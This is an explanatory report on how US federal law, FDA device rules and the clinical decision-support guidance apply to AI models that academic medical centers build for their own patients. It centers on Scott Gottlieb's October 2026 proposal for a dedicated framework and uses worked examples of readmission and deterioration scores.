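# Scott Gottlieb's proposal for a federal framework for AI models built in academic medical centers

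## Hospital-built AI models and the federal law that applies to them

An academic medical center is a hospital or health system, tied to a medical school, that treats patients, trains doctors and does research. Some of these centers build their own clinical AI models, which are software trained on data to produce predictions, recommendations or text for use in a patient's care. In October 2026 Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued in the journal JAMA Health Forum that Congress should write a specific regulatory framework for these models. He opposes both regulating them as commercial medical devices and leaving them unregulated. It is unclear what federal law already requires of a hospital that builds its own model.

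A hospital-built model is one that a hospital or health system develops for use on its own patients. The usual reason to build a model rather than buy one from a vendor is accuracy. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told the trade publication BioWorld in 2021 that hospital administrators want algorithms that are as accurate as possible for the people they treat, and are willing to develop them in-house. He was responding to a journal article that faulted the FDA for relying too heavily on algorithms developed at a single site, presumably out of concern that a model fitted to one hospital's patients will do badly on another's. A hospital that plans to use its model only on its own patients has little reason to share that concern. Hospitals also have patient data to work with. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, describes them analyzing the data in their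 record systems to develop predictive algorithms.

### From patient records to an alert

A readmission risk score, for example, estimates how likely a patient is to be back in the hospital within 30 days of going home. To build one, the hospital's data scientists start with the electronic health record, the database where staff enter diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes. Developers of clinical AI also use images and readings from medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024), but a readmission score doesn't need them. The team pulls several years of discharges and records what the staff knew on the day each patient left, such as age, diagnoses, kidney function and the number of recent admissions, and whether the patient came back within 30 days.

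A learning algorithm then searches for the weights on those facts that best separate the patients who returned from those who did not. In the simplest version, the model adds up the weighted facts to get a number z and turns it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A z of −1 gives a probability of about 0.27. The team holds back some of the records to check the predictions on patients the algorithm has never seen. Testing a model on patients from the hospital that will use it is called local validation. The team has to repeat it from time to time because the model becomes less accurate as patients and practice change (model drift).

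Clinicians also have to pick a threshold, the risk score above which the model flags a patient. Suppose that 15 of every 100 patients who go home return within 30 days. A threshold of 0.3 might flag 20 of the 100, including 8 of the 15 who return. Nurses would then call 20 patients and miss 7 of those 15. With a lower threshold, they would miss fewer but make more calls. Once the clinicians choose the threshold, engineers connect the model to the live record. The model then runs every morning on each patient due to leave, and a flag appears on the discharging doctor's screen.

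Nobody has sold anything at any point in this process. Much of the legal argument turns on that.

### When software is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, unless a statute excludes it (section 201(h), reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*). According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, software that only transcribes a doctor's notes probably falls outside the FDA's oversight, but if it starts to suggest diagnoses, that function could be a device.

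Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excluded software for administrative support of a health care facility, general wellness, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some decision-support software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient.

A readmission score may or may not be a device, depending on its use. If the hospital uses it only to decide how many follow-up appointments to hold open next week, that looks like administrative support. If the alert advises the doctor to change a patient's heart failure drugs before discharge, the purpose is medical, and the hospital would have to rely on the exclusion for decision support. A flag that prompts a nurse to phone the patient falls somewhere between the two. The FDA can usually determine a commercial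 product's intended use from its label and advertising. A hospital does not advertise a model it keeps to itself, but the FDA also counts a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as evidence of intent, according to *Step 1*, the opening page of its online guide for software developers.

Devices generally face premarket review, the FDA's examination of a device before its maker may sell it, unless their risk is low. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes:

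- **510(k) notification**, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in its intended use, its technological characteristics and its performance testing. Often this takes no clinical trial.
- **De Novo classification**, for a device of low or moderate risk that is novel, and so has no predecessor to match. The maker asks the FDA to place it in a lower risk class and supplies data on its risks and benefits to justify that.
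- **Premarket approval**, for the highest-risk class. The maker has to develop clinical evidence to support approval.

Whatever the route, device makers must also register with the FDA, run a quality system and report adverse events. The FDA reviews the device as submitted, so a manufacturer that later changes it may need to file again, unless the agency has accepted in advance a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes and how the maker will assess them. For a hospital that retrains its readmission model every six months, the rules on changes could be the most burdensome part of being a manufacturer.

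The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the middle of 2026, mostly through 510(k) and in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None of them appeared to use generative AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,451 at the end of 2025. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that 295 of those were authorized in 2025, and that randomized trials supported fewer than 2 percent of the cleared devices. These figures don't show how many hospital-built models are in use, because the FDA's list covers only devices authorized for marketing and omits models for which hospitals never sought authorization.

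### Whether the hospital is a manufacturer

If the readmission model is a device, does the hospital that built it for its own patients have to meet the same federal requirements as a device company?

The duties come from section 510 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration of producers of drugs or devices*. Anyone who owns or operates an establishment that manufactures devices must register with the FDA. Subsection (k), which gives the 510(k) its name, requires anyone who must register and plans to introduce a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution" to notify the agency at least 90 days ahead. A hospital can therefore avoid the 510(k) by showing either that it does not have to register or that it does not distribute anything commercially.

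The argument from commercial distribution looks strong on the text. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions* applies the phrase to a device "held or offered for sale" and excludes transfers between establishments of the same parent or affiliated company. A hospital that runs its own model on its own wards does not offer it to anyone, and a health system that shares a model among hospitals it owns also seems to fall outside the definition. But the argument is limited, because the statute refers to commercial distribution in the duty to list devices and not in the duty to register. Read literally, the statute could require a hospital to register as a manufacturer and then submit an empty list, which suggests that Congress did not have this case in mind.

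The FDA has also taken a broader view than the text of subsection (k) suggests. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) cites a 2011 rule on medical device data systems, the software that stores device readings and moves them around a hospital. The FDA wrote in the preamble that a hospital that develops its own software of this kind and uses it clinically is a device manufacturer, so a hospital could qualify without selling the software. Congress has since removed much of this software from the definition of a device, so the 2011 statement no longer applies to the products it was written for. It is still fairly good evidence of how the agency thinks about hospitals that write code.

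The statute also exempts from registration practitioners "licensed by law to prescribe or administer drugs or devices" who make devices solely for their own professional practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for device establishments*, at 21 CFR 807.65(d), repeats the exemption and names physicians, dentists and optometrists. The same regulation exempts people who make devices solely for research or teaching. This may cover an academic medical center while it is developing a model, but no longer applies once the model begins to guide ordinary care. A separate exemption for hospital staff covers only dispensing or providing a service with a "previously manufactured device", not making one.

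The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) illustrates the limits of "their own practice" with a hypothetical Dr. XYZ, who builds an app that records a patient's heartbeat through a smartphone. Dr. XYZ is not a manufacturer, even if he or she lets other physicians in the same group practice give the app to their patients, but would become one by promoting it to physicians at large. A hospital could try to build on this example, since the doctors of an academic medical center resemble a very large group practice. The guidance also treats the person who sets an app's specifications as its manufacturer, and not the developers who only turn those specifications into software. If a cardiologist specified the readmission model and the hospital's engineers only coded it, the cardiologist might be considered its maker and therefore be exempt.

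Thompson and Snyder reject this kind of reasoning. They would exempt a physician who writes an algorithm for personal use in the clinic, but not an organization that hires data scientists to build models with some input from physicians. They note that practically all clinical software has had such input, including the software that companies sell. They also argue that the exemption makes sense because state medical boards license and discipline doctors, but the boards have no process for reviewing software written by engineers. In some states, they add, a corporation may not practice medicine, so a hospital there would have trouble claiming that the model is part of its medical practice. This seems to explain correctly why the exemption exists, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Dr. XYZ example, since the FDA set no limit on the size of the group.

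Hospitals sometimes appeal to the broader principle that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. The relevant provision, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), is narrower and protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a "legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition. It contains nothing about making a device, and a hospital that invokes it for an unreviewed model has to assume that the model is lawful, which is the point in dispute. The registration exemption rests on section 510 itself. Thompson and Snyder treat it as the FDA's way of carrying out the practice-of-medicine provision, but the exemption dates from 1977 and Congress added the provision in 1997.

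Outside software, the FDA has already treated hospitals as manufacturers. When hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices, the agency called that manufacturing and applied its device rules, a position that Congress endorsed in 2002, by Thompson and Snyder's account. Those hospitals were saving money and had no customers for the devices, much like a hospital with a readmission model, but they were working on products that a company had already put on the market. The 3D printing of devices inside hospitals is a closer comparison because the hospital makes the device from scratch. The FDA's discussion paper *3D Printing Medical Devices at the Point of Care* (December 2021) floated several arrangements, and the trade magazine 24x7 reported that in one of them the hospital would take on all of a manufacturer's responsibilities. The paper carried a disclaimer that it conveyed no current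 policy. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA's Regulatory Framework for 3D Printing of Medical Devices* (2022) called the line between device manufacturing and medical practice "blurry" and doubted that the FDA had the resources to oversee hundreds of hospitals it does not normally regulate.

Practitioners' and commentators' accounts of the current law are hard to reconcile. In *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff tells hospitals that there is no general exemption for software used only within a health system. According to the essay in The Regulatory Review, internally developed models "frequently" fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Neither gives a statutory argument, and the law firm has some reason to stress the risk because it sells compliance advice. The FDA would probably consider a hospital that builds a device with hired engineers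 to be a manufacturer. The hospital probably has a respectable argument that it does not owe a 510(k), but it would be unwise to count on winning. Its chances probably improved in March 2025, when a federal court struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests, which hospitals also make for themselves.

A hospital may never need to make the argument, because the FDA may use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce a requirement that it says applies. The agency does this openly for software that may meet the definition of a device but poses a lower risk to the public. A readmission score is a better candidate for this treatment than a model that sets chemotherapy doses. Enforcement discretion protects a hospital much less than an exemption, which would remove the duty to register with the FDA. Under enforcement discretion, the hospital still has that legal duty,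 and the FDA can start enforcing it by revising a guidance document, without a vote in Congress.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) describes the reach of two other federal bodies involved in clinical AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services can influence hospitals through its conditions for payment, but as of February 2026 those conditions included no requirements specific to AI. The federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, requires developers of certified record systems to disclose how the AI tools they supply work, but its rules do not cover models that a hospital's own staff built.

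## What Gottlieb proposed in October 2026

Gottlieb ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and is now at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), summarizes his October article and reports that three experts support his plan. RAPS's trade publication, Regulatory Focus, interviewed the experts.

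The hospital that built the readmission score is now roughly in both of the positions Gottlieb rejects, because it may have a device maker's duties by law but face no regulation in practice. A statute could give hospitals duties that they can meet and that somebody checks.

The FDA could do part of this without Congress. Section 510 lets the agency exempt more classes of people from registration by regulation if it finds that registering them is not necessary to protect public health. But an exemption only removes duties, so the FDA would probably need new authority from Congress to impose duties designed around hospitals, especially for software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device.

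### What a bill would have to define

The RAPS summary gives the scope of the plan, though a bill would still have to define much of it. The summary does not specify what evidence a center would have to produce, who would oversee the center, or what would happen when a center shares or sells a model. Gottlieb's earlier articles can't settle these points because they cover medical AI in general or commercial software.

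The phrase "developed and used in academic medical centers" could cover only models that stay where their developers work, or any model that passes between such centers. If one teaching hospital gave its readmission score to another, the second hospital would fall outside the framework on the narrow reading. Under the wider reading, a model could spread to dozens of hospitals whose patients its developers have never seen, and local validation at the first hospital would give the others little assurance that the model works for their patients.

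A tie to a medical school is also only a rough sign that a hospital has researchers who can test a model properly. Some large health systems without a medical school employ many data scientists, and some teaching hospitals employ few. If a community hospital builds the same readmission score, its patients face the same risks, but a bill limited to academic centers would leave that hospital under present law.

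Another question is what counts as developing a model. Gottlieb discussed language models, AI that reads and writes text, in a talk at a rural health summit in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Health systems that want to use them for diagnosis have to build their own or adapt existing ones, according to *Why Scott Gottlieb Thinks All Doctors Will Use LLMs Soon*, an account of the talk on the website of his speakers' bureau, WWSG. Few hospitals could afford to train a large language model from scratch, so adaptation will probably be more common. A hospital might train a company's model further on its own notes, or only write instructions for it and connect it to the patient record. In the second case, the company could still change the underlying model, and the hospital would be responsible for software it does not control.

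Once a center licenses its model to other hospitals for a fee, there seems to be little reason to exempt the model from the rules for vendors' products. But if the framework were less strict than device law, a university could develop a model under the framework, use it to treat thousands of patients, and later form a company to sell it. That might be a sensible way to gather evidence before FDA review, but it might also become a way to postpone the review. Much would depend on whether Congress let the FDA accept the hospital's own records as evidence, and whether the hospital had collected them with that use in mind.

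### Three supporters

The Regulatory Focus headline, "Experts favor a new regulatory framework", is broader than the reporting, which rests on three interviews. The RAPS summary does not name the interviewees or give their reasons. Their support shows that some people with relevant knowledge find the idea reasonable, which is of some help to a plan that would need allies in Congress.

It can't show how common that view is. Even if the reporter had picked three experts at random from the whole field, three supporters out of three would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with support as low as 37 percent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05). Reporters instead call people they know or people with an interest in the subject, and those who dislike a proposal may decline to comment. Supporting a new framework in principle is also easier than accepting a particular overseer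 or burden of evidence. Other experts want something different from Congress. For example, a contributor to Penn LDI, a health economics institute, has called for a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight.

### From established processes to a new statute

In 2023, Gottlieb put more weight on the regulatory tools the FDA already had. In *Strategies for Regulating Disruptive Medical Technologies*, Gottlieb (2023) considered devices that use large language models and learn from clinical data. He thought they offered an unprecedented opportunity to advance medicine, but found it uncertain how the FDA would regulate them. He looked for guidance in how the agency had handled earlier new technologies, some of which he had dealt with as commissioner. His first lesson was to begin with established processes.

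*Regulators Face Novel Challenges as Artificial Intelligence Tools Enter Medical Practice*, which the speakers' bureau also carries, suggests that regulators could accept an AI tool for a narrow indication, meaning one stated medical use, with a label that helps users understand its limits. It also recommends that regulators consider how much the output is meant to influence a clinician's decision. They would treat a tool that informs a doctor's judgment differently from one whose output decides the matter.

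By 2024 Gottlieb had turned to legislation. He proposed using the VALID Act, a bill on diagnostic tests that Congress never enacted, as a blueprint for medical AI.

Gottlieb next criticized an FDA guidance document from September 2022, which narrowed the range of decision-support software that the agency considers exempt from premarket review. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) argued that the guidance departed from the 21st Century Cures Act. He warned that software could now count as a medical device because it combines several kinds of patient data, such as scans, laboratory results and consultation reports. If a company built such a tool into an electronic health record, the whole record system might count as a device too.

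Gottlieb said that health record companies had already responded to the older rules by leaving out features that would bring them under FDA oversight. Other firms sold those features as separate modules, each with its own FDA review. He considered this manageable for a tool that analyzes only laboratory data or only images. But a tool that is useful because it reads the entire record is much harder to sell as a separate module, and he feared that companies would not offer it.

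He supported this with a study of ChatGPT-4. The chatbot reasoned better about clinical cases than the participating doctors did, yet giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb partly blamed the separate portal that the doctors had to open, and suggested that building the tool into the medical record might help. That is plausible, but the study would have had the same result if the doctors had read the chatbot's advice and discounted it, in which case showing the advice in the record would help much less.

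Gottlieb proposed dropping premarket review for tools that add to a clinician's information but do not make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. Medical record companies could bring these tools to market if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use evidence from ordinary care to verify that the tools improved medical decisions.

Gottlieb did not want software to count as a device solely because it can synthesize information. But if the software is not a device, it is unclear what power the FDA would have to set criteria for it or to demand evidence about it afterwards. The agency could keep calling the software a device and waive the review, but companies would then still face the legal uncertainty he was complaining about. Congress could solve this problem by creating a category with its own duties, and the October 2026 proposal asks for something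 similar for one group of developers. This may be how he got from one position to the other, though that is inferred from the two proposals.

When the article appeared, it looked possible for the FDA to change its policy without Congress. MedTech Dive reported that President Trump had ordered agencies to revoke policies that hinder American AI innovation, and that experts thought the 2022 guidance might be one of them. RAPS reported that the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, had also petitioned for the guidance to be removed. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, judged the changes useful but modest. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had also promised a "new regulatory framework for AI", but he later resigned. A framework that depends on one commissioner's plans is fragile, which is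 a fair argument for putting it in a statute.

### Replacing tasks, and letting models change

In a second 2025 article, also in JAMA Health Forum, Gottlieb wrote about productivity in medicine. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Scott Gottlieb in JAMA* (2025), a blog post with an AI-written summary of the article, traces his argument to Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with those in trades where output per hour has grown. Medicine looks similar when economists count visits and procedures but ignore better health. According to the summary, Gottlieb concludes that AI has to safely take over some of doctors' tasks, such as interpreting tests, triage and routine decisions, so that one clinician can care for more patients, because making doctors better informed will not solve the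 problem.

This is hard to reconcile with his February article, in which he proposed exempting tools from premarket review only if they do not make decisions autonomously. Software that replaces a doctor's reading of a scan would probably fail that condition, so his earlier proposal would leave the tools he expects to raise productivity most under full FDA review.

In the productivity article, Gottlieb gives a separate answer, which the summary calls "controlled algorithmic drift". Drift here means that the model keeps learning and changing, not that it loses accuracy. Gottlieb would let a model change as long as its performance stays above thresholds set in advance. If it fell below one, the model would need a new review.

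For example, the readmission score at launch flagged 20 of every 100 patients and caught 8 of the 15 who came back. Suppose the hospital and its regulator agree that the model must catch at least half of the returning patients and that at least a third of its flags must be correct. The second requirement stops the hospital from meeting the first by flagging nearly everyone. A retrained version that flags 24 patients and catches 9 meets both requirements, at 60 percent and 38 percent, so the hospital could deploy it without an application. A version that flags 16 and catches 7 finds only 47 percent of the returning patients and would go back for review. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA already accepts, is stricter in one respect, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes in advance.

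According to Discoveries in Health Policy, Gottlieb thinks that without such a system, developers avoid the FDA by labeling their tools for research use only, which keeps most of the tools out of ordinary care. An academic medical center has an obvious way to do this, since it already does research.

According to the summary, payment is a bigger obstacle than regulation. Medicare does not pay software vendors directly, and it bases doctors' fees partly on the labor a service takes. If AI halves the time needed to read a scan, Medicare may eventually cut the fee, so a doctor who bought the software would earn less per scan. Gottlieb's suggested remedies include covering the cost of AI in a single payment for a whole episode of care, expanding the temporary extra payments for new technology in outpatient departments, and creating a new category of Medicare benefit. If he is right about payment,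 new safety rules for hospital-built models would not alone lead hospitals to build many more of them.

### His financial interests

Gottlieb has disclosed that he is a partner in a venture capital firm and sits on company boards. These interests bear fairly directly on the February 2025 article, because investors in medical software gain when the FDA reviews less of it. How they bear on the October 2026 proposal is less clear. A hospital that builds its own readmission score doesn't need to buy one from a vendor, so a light framework would help hospitals compete with software companies, and a demanding one would help the companies. But university hospitals also produce new companies, and an investor might welcome models that have already been used on real patients for years. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at how a bill would treat models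 that leave the hospital, since those are the models investors would profit from.

### Doubts about hospitals, and interest in Congress

In a 2025 report discussed by Stanford Medicine (2025), Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, warned that no US health system could currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Gottlieb's proposal came a year later, but if Califf is right, Congress can't simply hand oversight to academic medical centers and expect them to notice when a model fails.

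The readmission score again shows why this is hard. Suppose the nurses' calls keep 4 of the 8 correctly flagged patients out of the hospital. Then 11 patients return, 4 of whom the model flagged. The hospital's records would show that the model caught 36 percent of returning patients and that a fifth of its flags were correct. It would fail both thresholds above because the calls it prompted worked. To tell a useful model from a failing one, the hospital would need a comparison group, for instance by withholding the calls from a random set of flagged patients for a time. That takes statisticians, an ethics review and money.

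A defender of Gottlieb's plan could reply that hospitals lack this capacity partly because nobody requires them to have it, and that academic centers are the most likely to acquire it. The alternative, FDA review, is also less demanding than it may sound. According to the same report, a device can get clearance without evidence that patients do better.

In 2025, before Gottlieb made his proposal, Senate appropriators asked the FDA whether it has the statutory tools it needs for clinical AI, according to RealClearHealth. They asked about clinical AI in general, not specifically about models that hospitals build themselves.

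## The exemption for decision-support software

Congress has already exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exemption's wording has not changed since 2016, but the FDA interpreted it narrowly in 2022 and more broadly in 2026. A hospital's model could therefore have become a device in 2022 and been freed from most of the resulting requirements in 2026, even if nobody had changed the model.

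### The four conditions

The exemption is in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Software has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, which may concern the patient or may be general, like a clinical guideline.
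3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and its developer does not intend him or her to rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

The exemption clearly covers a program that matches a patient's kidney disease to the published treatment guideline and shows the doctor both the guideline and the test results behind the match. The doctor can check the reasoning and disagree. Software that reads CT scans does not qualify, even if it explains its results well.

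The conditions depend on what the software does and what its developer intends, so they are the same for hospitals and companies. A hospital whose model meets them has none of a device maker's duties. Congress did not replace those duties with lighter ones, which differs greatly from what Gottlieb now proposes.

Congress let the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, bring exempt software back under FDA regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the finding and its evidence, then allow at least 30 days for comment before issuing a final order. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far it supports a clinician's judgment, whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the reasons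 for its recommendations, and who will use it and where. The FDA can regulate software in the highest-risk class of devices without such an order.

### How the FDA narrowed the exemption in 2022

The FDA issued final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, after a widely used sepsis model performed badly in hospitals. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* called the interpretation significantly narrower than the one in the agency's 2019 draft. Several kinds of software that had seemed exempt under the draft no longer qualified.

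Much of the narrowing came from how the FDA interpreted "recommendation". *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) treats software that offers a clinician a list of options as supporting a decision. It excludes software that gives one specific answer from the exemption, because such software directs the decision. The FDA counted a risk score for a specific disease or condition as a specific answer, which affected a great many hospital-built models because the kind of algorithm hospitals train on their records naturally produces a probability.

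The agency also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, such as an alarm meant to make a clinician intervene. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) that the exclusions for specific outputs and time-critical uses were new. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* pointed out that the FDA did not define "time-critical". Developers therefore had to guess whether a decision due by the end of a shift counted.

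The FDA justified both exclusions by pointing to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency thought this more likely when software gives a single answer and when the clinician has no time to look at anything else. It cited a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The concern is reasonable for hospitals too, but evidence from hospitals would have supported the rule better.

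In a less noticed part of the guidance, the FDA limited the "medical information about a patient" that exempt software may use to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. A learning algorithm may use information outside that limit. For example, it may find that the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test predicts how sick the patient is, even though clinicians wouldn't normally discuss the hour.

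### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Commissioner Makary said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post on the FDA Law Blog. The agency issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), on January 29 with a small correction.

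The FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores but did not declare them exempt. It still holds that software with a specific output fails the test. The agency now says it will use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Its examples include software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

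The reasoning is a little strange, because a 12 percent risk is not a treatment option. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA didn't broaden its reading of the exemption instead, since the effect on developers is the same for now.

The new policy's limits are also unclear. The FDA will regulate the cardiovascular model if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but the agency gives no cutoff between 24 hours and the 90 days of the transplant example. A readmission score, which looks 30 days ahead, falls between the two. It would probably get enforcement discretion if it used only ordinary entries in the patient's chart and showed the doctor the basis for its result. But the FDA still lists software as a device if it predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen level or other readings from a wearable, and it calls that use time-critical. A hospital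 could therefore lose enforcement discretion if it added data from a wristband to improve its score for heart failure patients.

Other changes help developers more clearly. Routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally no longer count as a "pattern". Information that clinicians do not commonly discuss can still qualify as medical if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. The hour of the blood test would still need such support. Developers may describe their methods in general terms suited to the user. The FDA also reversed itself on some examples. In 2022 it classified software as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 list of exempt software includes a program that notifies the doctor that a patient is in the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug.

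In its January 29 correction, the FDA removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from its explanation of what counts as a recommendation. But it kept examples in which software doesn't meet that definition because the decision is urgent. This makes no practical difference, because the FDA now also considers urgency when it assesses whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations, and software for urgent decisions fails that test.

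Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had often been too conservative about low-risk software, but they wondered whether it had now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them, and the FDA does not check whether anybody has validated a hospital-built score that falls under enforcement discretion.

### A deterioration score under both guidances

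Suppose a hospital builds a model to find patients on its general wards who are getting worse. About every six hours, when a nurse records a patient's vital signs, the model combines them with the patient's age, diagnoses and most recent blood results. It estimates the chance that the patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. The doctor sees a score of 18 percent and the factors that raised it most, such as fast breathing, low blood pressure and poor kidney function.

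The hospital has a fair argument that its inputs are acceptable. In 2022 the FDA defined a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and gave hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as an example. Vital signs taken every six hours are a less clear case, but a model that uses only the latest set is not really analyzing a sequence, and the 2026 wording strengthens this argument. Adding the trend over the past day would weaken it, because the FDA treats repeated measurements of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, as a pattern when software analyzes them over 24 hours.

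The inputs are also medical information under either guidance, since doctors talk about breathing rates and kidney function all the time.

Under the 2022 guidance, the model's output disqualifies it from the exemption, because the FDA would probably treat the 18 percent as a specific output and because the decision is urgent. The 2026 guidance removes most of the objection to the score but not the objection to urgency. The model also provides a list of factors, as the statute seems to require, but the FDA says in both guidances that a clinician with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to review it. The model is therefore a device under both, and the 2026 revision does not exempt one of the most obvious tools a hospital might build.

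The result changes if the model instead estimates the patient's risk of dying within a year, so that the doctor can ask what care the patient wants. The doctor then has time to look at the reasons for the estimate. The FDA would probably have called this version a device in 2022 because it produces a risk score, but in 2026 the agency would probably take no action against the hospital.

If the hospital adds software that reads the patient's chest X-ray, the one-year model becomes a device that the FDA intends to regulate. Enforcement discretion covers only software that meets all the other conditions, and analyzing an image violates one of them. The model would still qualify if it took the same finding from the radiologist's written report. This rule is easy to apply, but whether a person or a program read the image is a crude guide to risk.

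Software also loses the exemption if it hides the reasons for its advice, just as it does when the X-ray is added. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and tells doctors its purpose, its intended patients and a summary of its performance. It is still a device, because doctors cannot see which inputs it considered, how the cases were distributed among the sites, or which variables most influenced the advice. For a model with thousands of inputs, a short list of the most influential variables may only approximate how it arrived at the score, and the FDA does not discuss how accurately the list must reflect the model's reasoning.

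| Version of the model | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk within 24 hours, reasons shown | Device | Device |
| Risk within a year, reasons shown | Probably a device | Probably enforcement discretion |
| Risk within a year, reasons hidden | Device | Device |
| Risk within a year, software reads the X-ray | Device | Device |
| List of non-urgent follow-up options, reasons shown | Exempt | Exempt |

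The last row shows an odd incentive for hospitals. A team could put the same algorithm on firmer legal ground by withholding the probability and showing only a list of next steps, but the doctor would then know less.

### Whether the FDA departed from the statute

The 2022 guidance drew objections from Congress and industry. Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that it deviated unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. By January 2026 Cassidy chaired the Senate health committee, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) listed him among critics who thought the FDA had added conditions that had no basis in the statute.

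Gottlieb's February 2025 article similarly argued that Congress and the FDA of 2017 to 2019 had wanted to regulate this software by how it presents its analysis to clinicians, not by how they use the information. Under the policies of those years, software stayed outside FDA oversight if it explained its recommendations or gave information without explicitly recommending treatment. The 2022 guidance made a tool's status depend partly on whether clinicians would have the time or inclination to think for themselves.

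The statute supports him fairly well. Congress mentioned neither risk scores nor urgency in the four conditions. It listed the clinician's opportunity to review the software's reasons, and the clinician's work setting, among the factors for the Secretary to consider before bringing exempt software back under regulation by order. If the FDA can get the same result by reinterpreting the exemption in a guidance document, it is hard to see why Congress required a published finding and a comment period for such an order. Gottlieb did not make this argument, but it is probably the best one for his position.

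But Gottlieb's account of what Congress wanted doesn't fit the last of the four conditions well. That condition is partly about use, since software fails it if the developer intends clinicians to rely primarily on it. A team that builds an alarm for a night shift knows that the doctor will often act first and check later. The FDA's position on urgent software therefore has a reasonable basis in the text. Its 2022 position on risk scores had a much weaker one, because a doctor can weigh a one-year risk against everything else in the chart, as with a laboratory result.

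Gottlieb's warnings about combined data and whole medical record systems also went further than the law. The 2022 guidance listed as exempt a program that considers family history, earlier mammogram results and a genetic test result before suggesting extra breast screening. The statute also forbids the FDA to regulate an exempt function as a device merely because it shares a product with one that isn't exempt. The agency may consider the exempt function only for its effect on the other one. A company that sells record systems would still have to take the AI feature itself through review, and that might be enough to deter it.

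Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School who directs a research program on drug regulation and law, disagreed. He told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in health care delivery, because so little is known about how AI interacts with clinicians' decisions and because it could substantially harm patients. He thought companies should welcome this oversight, since doctors and patients would have more confidence in products whose data the FDA had reviewed.

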